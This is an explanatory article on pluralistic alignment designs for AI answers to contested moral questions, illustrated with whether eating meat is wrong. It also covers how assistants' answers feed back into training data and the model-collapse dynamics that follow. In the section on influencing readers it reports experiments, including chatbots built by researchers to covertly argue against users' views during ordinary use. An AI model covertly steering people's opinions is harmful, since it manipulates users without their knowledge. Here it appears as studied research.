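# Overton, Steerable and Distributional Pluralism in AI Moral Answers, and Their Effects on Future Training Data

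## The three designs, shown on one moral question

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of research that tries to make AI systems represent people who disagree with one another, instead of fitting every answer to one averaged preference. An AI assistant can respond to a contested moral question by listing the answers reasonable people give (Overton pluralism), answering from a perspective the user picks (steerable pluralism), or giving different answers on different occasions, each as often as some population would give it (distributional pluralism). Assistants' answers also end up in the text used to train later models, so the choice of design affects which moral views those models learn, and in what proportions.

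### Why a model has more than one answer

A large language model begins as a text predictor. Developers collect a vast amount of writing, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the writers don't know their text was included, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write a reply, software draws tokens one after another from those probabilities. Repeating the process can produce a different reply, so the model has a distribution over answers.

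That distribution tends to follow the text. Suppose people answer some question in several ways, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the model gives those answers probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Training tries to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which averages −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ and is smallest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. A model that put all its probability on the most common answer would face an unlimited penalty whenever the text contained a different one. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named and defined the three designs, uses this argument to suggest that plain text prediction pushes a model towards the mix of opinion among internet users. It adds that this holds only roughly. A model can memorise text it sees repeatedly, and the surrounding words often indicate which answer will follow, so a vegan recipe blog and a cattle farmers' forum call for different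 predictions.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, and commonly have people rate or rank its outputs, fit a second model to those ratings, and train the assistant to give replies that the second model scores highly. This procedure doesn't reward giving answers in the right proportions. If raters prefer one answer six times in ten, the assistant scores best by giving that answer every time. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training on survey questions, using a distance that is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution as the population's. For Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and it rose in nearly all their comparisons. Those models are several generations old. Newer ones often write out intermediate steps before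 the final answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits with significant gains in capability, but they still have a distribution over final answers. Anyone can estimate it by asking the same question a hundred times and counting the answers.

### The definitions

Sorensen and colleagues start from a question x and its possible answers y. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Designers may add restrictions of their own, for safety for instance. The Overton window is then the set of all reasonable answers:

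W(x) = { y : y is a reasonable answer to x }

A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its output covers the whole window, M(x) = W(x), with nothing unreasonable added. One long reply can do this if it brings all the answers together. Sorensen and colleagues mainly had advice in mind. Assistants often give confident but inconsistent advice, and it sways people, whereas a reply that includes several judgments gives the user something to deliberate about.

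Steerable pluralism adds a second input, an attribute a, which might be a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. The model is steerable if its reply M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that the reply follows from a or is at least consistent with it. The purpose is customisation, because a model tuned so heavily to one outlook that it cannot adopt another is not much use to people with a different outlook. Some attributes constrain the answer more than others. A particular ethical theory may allow only one reply to a moral dilemma, while members of a culture may disagree about it.

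For distributional pluralism the extra ingredient is a population G, and the model must be as likely to give each answer as G is:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y

Statisticians call this calibration. Sorensen and colleagues proposed the design for simulating populations, testing survey questions before putting them to people, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. They thought it was a poor fit for settings such as customer support, where a company wants predictable behaviour.

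None of the three designs was meant to protect the training data of later models. Sorensen and colleagues also didn't expect one model to satisfy all the definitions at once, and wrote that Overton pluralism may be at odds with distributional pluralism. The two can conflict because most people answer a moral question with their own opinion, so a model that always replies with a survey of opinions gives a reply that hardly anyone in the population would give.

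### Is it wrong to eat meat?

One question can serve to compare the designs: "Is it wrong to eat meat?" Suppose that the human-written part of the moral corpus (the training text that states, argues or applies moral views) contains four answers in these invented shares:

- A: eating meat is permissible, 60%.
- B: it is permissible only if the animals are treated well, 30%.
- C: it is wrong, 8%.
- D: all commercial use of animals is wrong, 2%.

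Each passage counts once, under the strongest claim it makes, so the shares add up to 100%. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, A is moral omnivorism, B is a conditional form of it, and C is moral vegetarianism. D includes moral veganism, which also condemns consuming animal products such as eggs and milk, but D also covers leather, wool and anything else from animals that people sell. B reflects a concern common outside philosophy. When YouGov polled 1,000 American adults in April 2023, 53% said that humane slaughter was very important to whether eating an animal is acceptable.

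Suppose also that the population the model should represent holds the four views in the same proportions as they appear in the text. The assistants would then reply roughly as follows. The baseline is the single-answer assistant, which gives nearly everyone the most favoured answer.

| Assistant | A reply to one user | Replies to 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | "No, eating meat is morally permissible." | A, nearly every time |
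| Overton | "People disagree. Some think it is permissible. Some think so only if the animals are treated well. Others think eating meat is wrong, and some of them object to all commercial use of animals." | All four views, every time |
| Steerable, for a user who asks for an animal-rights view | "On that view, yes. Animals have a right to life, and killing them for food violates it." | Whatever mix of perspectives the users pick |
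| Distributional | "No, it is permissible." Another user may get "Yes, it is wrong." | About 60 A, 30 B, 8 C and 2 D |

Of every 100 users, 60 get the same reply from the distributional assistant as from the single-answer one, so the two look identical to most users. The difference appears only in the full set of replies, which is what matters for training data.

Two entries in the table depend on choices that the definitions leave open. D has only 2% support, too little to count as a swath of the population, so it belongs in the Overton window only if the arguments for it count as suggestive evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that designers could set a minimum level of support by polling. A cut-off of 5% would remove D, and 10% would also remove C. The definition of steerable pluralism does not settle how the assistant should reply to a user who names no perspective.

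### Whose judgments count

Each of these replies depends on which people the model is supposed to represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research up to October 2026, uses a taxonomy with two layers, the objective (Overton, steerable or distributional) and the human reference (an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup). A claim that a model is pluralistic can be tested only if it specifies both. The 29 papers that did so were spread unevenly across the combinations. Every Overton study among them used an aggregate population, so none tested whether a model covers the views found within a particular country or subgroup.

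A distributional model's answer to the meat question depends heavily on whose views it reproduces. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 166 Survey* (2026), 41% of US adults surveyed in May 2025 called eating meat morally acceptable, 4% called it morally wrong, and 54% said it was not a moral issue. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* asked English-speaking philosophers whether eating animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 47% chose only omnivorism, 24% only vegetarianism and 17% only veganism, and the rest gave other answers. A distributional model of American adults would reply "wrong" about 4 times in 100, and one of philosophers about 40 times. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the philosophers had no "not a moral issue" option.

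The Overton window also changes. For American adults, it has to include the view that eating meat is not a moral issue, which is missing from the invented example, and the case for listing "wrong" is weaker. A developer could even argue that when only 4% call something wrong, "not wrong" has overwhelming majority support and counts as correct, which would leave no range of views to list. The philosophers' answers don't support that argument, because no option reaches half.

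Steerable pluralism has the same problem even though the user supplies the perspective, because somebody still has to check whether the reply is faithful to the people who hold it. Suppose a user asks for the answer an American vegetarian would give. The obvious reply, a moral argument about animals, would misrepresent many American vegetarians. Among the Americans in YouGov's poll who had ever been vegetarian, 55% gave health as a reason and only 29% gave moral reasons.

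Dividing a population into smaller groups reveals differences that a national figure hides. *The association between eating behaviour and moral views on animals* (Bagus, Thiede and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 571 Germans aged 8 to 74. The youngest children tended to condemn eating meat whether or not they ate it themselves. From about age ten, meat-eaters were more likely to approve than disapprove, while vegetarians and vegans disapproved at every age. The data are suitable for comparing groups but not for estimating German opinion as a whole, because the researchers recruited extra vegetarians and vegans.

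A model can also match a whole population while getting every group in it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani show this with made-up numbers, but it can also be shown with real ones. Pew Research Center's *Eight-in-ten Indians limit meat in their diets* reports that 92% of Jains and 8% of Muslims in India described themselves as vegetarian. The survey asked about diet, not about right and wrong. In a group with equal numbers of Jains and Muslims, half would be vegetarian. A model that swapped the two religions' figures would also predict half, so it would pass any test that looked only at the total.

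### What a corpus can keep or lose

The moral text that models learn from can lose diversity in three separate ways. A view can disappear, as when neither people nor models write D any more. The shares can shift while every view remains, as when A goes from 60% to 90%. Or the variety within a view can shrink, so that C keeps its 8% but every text defending it makes the same argument in much the same words.

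Each view contains a lot of variety that could be lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments for C based on the pain farming causes, the killing, the control of animals or their treatment as mere tools, the harm to slaughterhouse workers and the damage to the environment. Philosophers who agree that the pain makes farming wrong still disagree about why. Some say causing it is cruel, some say it is impious, and others say no difference between humans and animals could justify it. A is just as varied. Some of its defenders deny that animals have moral status, while others see farming as a bargain in which animals get protection and care in return for their lives. Many meat-eaters give the everyday reasons discussed by Bagus and colleagues: eating meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice.

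Researchers in other fields have long drawn similar distinctions. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) uses three dimensions of diversity: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Variety and balance correspond to the views present and their shares, and both can also be measured for the reasons within a view. Disparity adds the distance between views, which a simple count ignores. For example, A and B are much closer to each other than A and D are. Estève and colleagues found that language researchers mostly count categories or average distances, and almost never measure balance by itself. This makes it harder to compare the three designs, because they differ considerably in how they affect the shares.

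A convenient measure that combines presence and shares is the effective number of views, the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For the meat example, the four terms of the sum are 0.306, 0.361, 0.202 and 0.078. They add up to 0.948, and exp(0.948) is about 2.6. So the corpus is as diverse as one with about 2.6 equally common views, although it contains four. Four equal shares would give exactly 4, and a corpus with only A would give 1. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare the claims that language models make. A simple count ignores how common each claim is. Doubling the effective number means twice the diversity, which isn't true of raw entropy because entropy is on a logarithmic scale.

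If D disappears and A takes its 2%, N falls by about 8%, from 2.58 to 2.36. The main alternative to N is the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen passages hold different views. It falls by about 4%, from 0.543 to 0.519. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that the Simpson index is less sensitive to rare items, which makes it the worse choice for anyone worried about small minorities.

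N does not depend on which view has which share, so a corpus with 60% D and 2% A would also score 2.58. It also does not measure the variety of reasons within each view. Counting combinations of view and reason would include that variety. The entropies then add, and the effective numbers multiply. If each view had five equally common reasons, the corpus would contain 2.58 × 5, or about 12.9, effective combinations. If C then shrank to a single reason, that figure would fall to about 11.3, while the effective number of views would stay at 2.58.

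Counting reasons is harder than counting views, because new wording can look like a new idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested five alternative phrasings of a prompt on 15 models. All five raised a diversity score computed from numerical representations of the replies, but more varied vocabulary and sentence structure could have raised it without any new ideas. The paper therefore also reports an effective number of ideas, which was 3.34 with the ordinary prompt and 3.99 with the prompt that gave the model a poet's persona.

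## How assistants' moral answers become training data

Suppose an assistant tells a user that eating meat is permissible. The user may paste the answer into a blog post, and a web crawler may later copy it. The developer may keep the conversation and train its next model on it. Developers also use models to write many answers like this one as training data and to grade other answers. The user may also come to agree with the answer and write about meat months later without using AI.

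These routes from one model's output to a later model's training together make up the training loop. Published, logged and purpose-made answers raise the synthetic share, s, which is the fraction of training text that models wrote. A reader's own writing doesn't raise s, but it can still change the mix of views.

### Answers published on the web

The public web is the largest source of training text, and much of it reaches developers through Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly scans the web and publishes each scan as an open archive. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 of these scans, from January 2019 to August 2026. They drew pages from each of six tiers of websites, grouped by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the other sites that link to a site. They counted only pages with at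 least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words.

Software then flagged the pages that looked AI-written or AI-edited. Such detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the raw share of flagged pages is misleading. The basic correction is simple. Let θ be the true share of pages with AI text, a the fraction of those pages that the detector catches, and b the fraction of human pages that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then f = aθ + b(1 − θ), which gives:

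θ = (f − b) / (a − b)

If a detector catches 75% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and flags 22% overall, the true share of AI pages is (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-flag rate, b, from the 30 scans made before 2022, when the web contained so little AI text that nearly every flag was a mistake. They estimated the catch rate, a, from collections of text whose origin was already known. Their full model lets both rates differ between kinds of page, which matters because the differences can be large. In the early scans, their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

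They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's sites, and 27.5% in the least central, which includes many small businesses and personal sites. It was 32.8% among English-only pages and 17.0% among pages with no English.

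The model's 95% interval for the overall figure, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Two detectors scored the English pages, but according to the fitted model, one of them flagged human and AI pages about equally often, so the estimate depends mostly on the other. The second detector caught only 36% of the AI writing in non-English test texts. These problems are much too small to explain the upward trend, but the exact level is less certain.

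Even an exact figure for the share of pages would not give s, because models learn from tokens and pages differ in length. The 24% of pages would hold about 14% of the text if AI pages were half as long as the others on average, and about 39% if they were twice as long. Developers also discard pages they consider low-quality, remove duplicates, and add books and other material. They can combine recent scans with older ones, which contain less AI text. The 24% also includes pages that a person wrote and AI only revised, where the opinions may be entirely the person's own.

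Moral text is a small and unusual part of all this, and its synthetic share could be higher or lower than average. The closest figures come from newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. The share was highest for weather (27.7%) and much lower for religion (5.3%) and for conflict and war (4.3%), which suggests that writers use AI less on morally sensitive subjects.

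The detector did, however, flag 4.56% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* that summer, compared with 0.71% of other articles. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, and most of their authors were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most, while veteran columnists hardly used it. All these newspaper figures are more than a year old, and the amount of AI text on the web has grown considerably since.

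Researchers have found examples of AI-written moral advice but haven't measured how common it is. Russell and colleagues found AI-written replies in *Dear Annie*, a popular advice column, and partly AI-written advice in a *Washington Post* column. They couldn't measure how often this happened in *Dear Annie* because the column appears on too many websites. Advice forums, where strangers argue about who behaved badly, would be even more useful to measure. Visokay and colleagues exclude short standalone posts and score a whole comment thread as one document, so their figures don't measure how much of the argument on forums comes from AI.

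Publication also involves curation, in which people or software select which outputs to keep, publish or reuse. People publish the answers they like or can use. They rarely disclose that they used AI. Of 200 flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand, only 7 disclosed it. This lack of disclosure makes such text harder for a developer to label or filter out.

### Chat logs

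A chat log preserves more than a published answer does, including the question, any perspective the user asked for, the replies the user disliked, and sometimes a rating. A developer can train a model to imitate the well-rated replies, use the ratings to learn what people prefer, or treat the users' messages as examples of how people think and write.

Whether a company can train on a conversation depends largely on the type of account. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allowed them to train on consumers' conversations unless the user turned off a setting, and excluded business customers' conversations by default. Anthropic had introduced its consumer policy that same year. These terms don't show how many conversations the companies train on. A company might use a small selection, or use conversations mainly to find out where its model fails.

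Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suspected that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from the users they have influenced. They looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website. If the loop exists, what users write should become less varied when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

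To test this, they used software to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. On their main measure, a set of messages is diverse if two randomly picked concepts tend to be far apart on the tree. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine.

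The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as early-stage evidence, which seems right, because a new version can change what people use a chatbot for, and OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations. The results fit the idea that models and users narrow each other's views, but they don't establish that training on chats caused the declines in diversity.

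### Synthetic data and AI feedback

Developers can have a model write thousands of moral questions and answer each one in a chosen style, then train another model on the results, without waiting for anyone to publish or rate an answer. They can also use AI feedback, in which a model compares two replies and picks the better one. The judging model's moral opinions never appear in the training text, but they influence which replies the assistant learns to give.

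In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which combined both techniques. A model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a list of written principles, and developers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model acting as a judge then compared pairs of replies using principles from the list, and its choices were used as feedback for further training. Whoever writes the list can decide whether the judge prefers a firm verdict on eating meat or a summary of the disagreement. Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because the same judge grades a huge number of replies.

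Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that synthetic data was central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1, although large quantities of it can make models worse in some circumstances. They add that AI can also shape training data less deliberately, because some of the people whom developers pay to label data pass the work on to AI models, and others are influenced by the AI they use. A dataset of "human" moral judgments may therefore also contain a model's judgments.

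Synthetic data gives developers direct control over the proportions of different moral views in the training data. A developer could generate text expressing the four views on meat in the ratio 60 to 30 to 8 to 2, in equal numbers, or with only view A. Outsiders can sample the public web but not a company's private training set, so they can't check which mix it used. They also can't estimate how much synthetic moral text enters training nearly as easily as they can estimate how much AI text is on web pages.

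### Readers who later write in their own words

An answer can also influence training data that contains none of its words, by changing what a reader thinks and then writes. Most experiments test only whether the answer changes what the reader thinks.

Some earlier work used the bridge dilemma, which asks whether it is right to push one person off a bridge to save several others. In a May 2023 experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), some participants read advice with a supporting argument and others read the advice alone. The researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT for some participants and to a moral advisor for others. The advice influenced judgments even without the argument.

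Later experiments used real conversations. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. In half the dilemmas, doing harm would produce a better overall result, while in the rest it would not and was therefore wrong under both theories. The researchers compared people's judgments on the two kinds of dilemma to score each person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately.

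Each chatbot strengthened its own kind of moral thinking in participants and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the differences were still substantial, at 0.53 and 0.73. A second study, of 274 Americans, found that the effects could spread to topics the conversations hadn't covered. By making people more deontological, the rule-based chatbot reduced their support for most of 11 proposed policies, on subjects from assisted dying to compulsory vaccination. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on policy opinions.

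Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter rating if theirs was below five and a more lenient one if it was above. Among participants it pushed in both directions, the average low rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the average high rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, both averages had moved slightly closer still to the middle. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by chance when people answer twice, which could also explain the shift. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out, but with so few participants the size of the effect remains uncertain.

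In another experiment, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments. The experiment had no comparison group that read counterarguments from people, so the same arguments might have had the same effect if people had written them.

All these chatbots argued for a position. In written conversations, AI persuades more effectively than human experts do, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to a model changed British people's political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a fixed message from it. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. An assistant's answer should therefore have more influence on a user who discusses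 it than on someone who later reads it on a web page.

Covert arguments during ordinary chatbot use changed opinions much less than a single openly persuasive conversation did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

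This result makes it unlikely that occasional moral remarks in everyday chats are changing opinion on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about users who ask a moral question directly. Someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong has chosen the subject and wants an answer, as in the open conversation, although the assistant may not try to persuade them. The experiment was also about economic policy, and people may hold their moral views more or less firmly than their economic ones.

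The most useful experiment for comparing the three designs would give some people a one-sided answer and others a many-sided one, but such direct comparisons are scarce. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed a social issue with a chatbot and then with another person. The chatbot opposed whatever they said, supported it, or remained balanced. People who talked to the opposing chatbot were significantly more likely to change their initial opinion than the others, although the human discussion may have caused some of the changes.

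An assistant that gives a single answer would agree with some users and contradict others. In the meat example, answer A contradicts the 40% who hold another view, and any of them it persuaded would move towards A. A balanced answer is designed not to favour any view. The study is too small to show how much difference this would make across a population.

AI writing tools can also influence people as they write. Song and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which an assistant's suggestions favoured one side of an issue, and the people writing with it became more likely to adopt that side. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) helps explain how this can happen, using interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept suggestions, which left less for developing their own ideas. They didn't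 notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

AI help can make a text more neutral or more partisan. In a small study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy AI use raised the share of essays that took no side by 68.9% relative to people writing without AI, so a share of 20% would become about 34%. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found a polarising effect instead, strongest when a model expanded a writer's bullet points into a paragraph. The results may differ because the essay writers could leave the conclusion to the model, while writers in the second study had already given it their reasons for holding a particular opinion.

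*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style. This suggests that AI's influence on human writing is already large enough to measure, though it doesn't establish that moral views have also become less varied. A detector of AI-generated text would miss this influence in text people wrote unaided.

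### Which routes the three designs favour

None of these studies compared Overton, steerable and distributional assistants, so the likely route by which each kind's answers become training data is inferred from what the answers look like and why people would want them.

An Overton answer reads like an encyclopaedia entry or a magazine explainer, so someone who needs that kind of page can publish it almost unchanged. Such answers probably enter training data mainly through the web, and the rise in neutral essays among heavy AI users is consistent with this. If the result for balanced chatbots holds up, Overton answers are less likely to spread by changing readers' minds, although they may introduce readers to a view that is new to them. Overton answers would also be convenient as synthetic data, because a single answer contains every view the developer wants to include.

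People often ask for a particular perspective because they need a text that argues for it, such as an opinion piece or a speech. Steerable answers should therefore reach the web too, but as advocacy under the user's name, usually without the instruction that produced them. When someone asks out of curiosity, the answer is more likely to stay in the chat log with the instruction.

A distributional assistant gives each person a verdict, often a short one that few people have a reason to publish. Its answers are most likely to return to training data through chat logs, or through synthetic data if a developer uses it to simulate a population. Complete logs would preserve the proportions in which it answered, but logs selected by user ratings might not. Suppose users hold the four views on meat in the original shares, receive answers at random in the same shares, and approve only of answers they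 agree with. Among the approved answers, A's share would rise from 60% to 79%, and D's would fall from 2% to less than 0.1%.

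## How repeated training changes the balance of views

Each time developers train a new model on text that includes earlier models' answers, the mix of views in the moral corpus can shift. A simple equation describes one round of this loop:

c(t+1) = (1 − s)h + s q(c(t))

Here c(t) is the mix of views in the corpus at round t, h is the mix in newly written human text, and s is the synthetic share. The function q gives the mix of views in the answers of an assistant trained on the corpus. In the meat example, h is 60% A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D.

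If the assistant reproduces the mix of views in its corpus exactly, so that q(c) = c, repeated training moves the corpus back towards the mix in human text. Suppose D has vanished from the corpus and half of each round's text is synthetic. D's share rises to 1% after one round, 1.5% after two and 1.75% after three, because people keep writing in favour of it. In general, each round multiplies the gap between the corpus and human text by s, the synthetic share.

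A lasting change requires another cause. Chance and selection can make an assistant's answers differ from the text it learned from, and its answers can change h by influencing readers.

### Chance

Suppose people stop writing, and each new corpus consists only of n texts generated by the latest model. Even a model that favours no view will, by chance, produce too much of one and too little of another. If n is 100, D's 2% amounts to two texts on average, but there is a 13% chance that no text expresses it. The next model would then have no examples of D, and D could not come back.

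Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, calculated how quickly this process destroys diversity. If H is the probability that two randomly chosen texts differ (the Simpson index again), its expected value after t rounds is:

H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

The factor comes from the chance of picking the same text twice. When two texts are picked at random from the new corpus, with repeats allowed, both picks are the same text with probability 1/n, and so cannot differ. Otherwise the two texts are separate draws from the previous model, so they differ as often as two texts from the previous corpus did. In the meat example, H starts at 0.543 and would take 69 rounds to halve with 100 texts, or 693 with 1,000.

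In the end only one view is left. Seddik and colleagues prove that each view's chance of surviving equals its starting share, so A would take over in 60% of cases and D in 2%. Chance is therefore not biased against small views, and D's expected share stays at 2% throughout. But that share is an average over all cases, and D eventually disappears in 98% of them.

If millions of texts discuss eating meat, chance alone won't remove any of the four views in a realistic number of rounds. Rare arguments are more likely to disappear by chance. In the mathematical model, n counts only the texts that continue a particular context, and there may be few of those even in an enormous corpus. An argument that appears in an average of one text per round has a 37% chance of being absent from a given round.

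### Model collapse and the supply of human text

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, coined the term "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on earlier models' output. Rare content disappears first, and after many rounds almost all variety is gone. One cause is chance, and another is that a model may be unable to represent its training text accurately, however much of it there is.

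Early studies mostly assumed that each model's output replaced the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that text on the web tends to accumulate instead. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got worse at predicting stories they hadn't seen when new output replaced the old data, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the output to all the earlier data.

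They also proved a version of this for linear models, which are much simpler than language models. When new data replaces the old, every round adds about the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. When data accumulates, each later round's data is a smaller part of the total, and the error stays below a fixed ceiling. A larger dataset is not enough by itself, because language models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but was fully synthetic.

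Accumulation did not preserve everything in an experiment with images of faces, where later models still produced both men and women but lost details such as glasses. The equivalent in moral text would be a corpus that keeps A and B but loses the less common arguments for C.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new human data after the start. If people keep writing, even the version of the loop that replaces its corpus every round doesn't run down to a single view. Suppose each of the n texts has probability s of coming from the model and 1 − s of coming from a person. By the same reasoning as before, expected diversity settles at this fraction of its level in human text:

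(1 − 1/n)(1 − s²) / (1 − s²(1 − 1/n))

With a synthetic share of 90%, the fraction is 95% for 100 texts and 99.5% for 1,000 texts. A small supply of human writing has such a large effect because it keeps reintroducing views that chance has removed.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a much more general result for a corpus that accumulates both human and AI text. If new human text is a constant fraction of what is added, the models converge on the distribution of human text. The theorem holds for any type of model whose error shrinks at a steady rate as it gets more data.

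Convergence can be slow, though. When the model learns quickly, the error remaining after t rounds shrinks roughly as t to the power −(1 − s), where s is the synthetic share. At a synthetic share of one half, cutting an error to a tenth of its size takes about 100 times as many rounds. A corpus that replaced its text every round would need only four rounds, because it would discard old mistakes along with the old text. Accumulating text therefore protects rare views from sudden loss, but it also keeps past distortions in the training data.

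The models also converge on whatever human text developers collect, which may not represent people in general. Wang and colleagues show that if the human sample always has the same bias, the models end up with that bias. For example, if people who write about meat online are unusually likely to hold C, even a loop that works perfectly will settle on the mix of views found online. Developers could correct this by improving the sample over time, and the theorem also covers that case.

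An earlier experiment by Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, had more discouraging results. They trained a small model from scratch for 50 rounds on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", whose correctness a computer can check. They tried four ways of assembling each new dataset, and diversity fell in all of them. With only synthetic data, the model was producing a single expression by round 39. When the dataset grew each round and 10% of each addition was fresh data, diversity fell much more slowly. Meanwhile, the share of correct expressions rose, so a developer who checked only for mistakes would have thought the model was improving.

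Part of the disagreement may come from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next words. At a temperature of 1 the model follows its learned probabilities, and at lower temperatures it exaggerates the differences between them. Briesch and colleagues used 0.8. If that setting acted on whole views instead of single words, one round would raise A from 60% to 66% and cut D from 2% to 0.9%. Text generated at 0.8 also doesn't meet the assumption in Wang and colleagues' theorem that synthetic text is a fair sample of what the model has learned.

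### Selection

People add to the distortion when they choose which outputs to keep. For instance, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, and the user enlarges a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when each new model learns from outputs selected this way.

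In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how appealing the output is. When K is very large, the share p of a view changes each round as follows:

p(t+1) = p(t) × e^r / (the average of e^r over all outputs)

The ratio between two views' shares therefore changes by the same factor every round. Suppose e^r is 10% higher for A than for the other views on meat. If the models learned only from chosen outputs, A would rise from 60% to 80% in ten rounds and pass 99% within 50. If each choice were between only two outputs, A's ratio to the other views would grow by about 5% each round instead of 10%, but the outcome would be the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that only the most appealing outputs remain in the long run.

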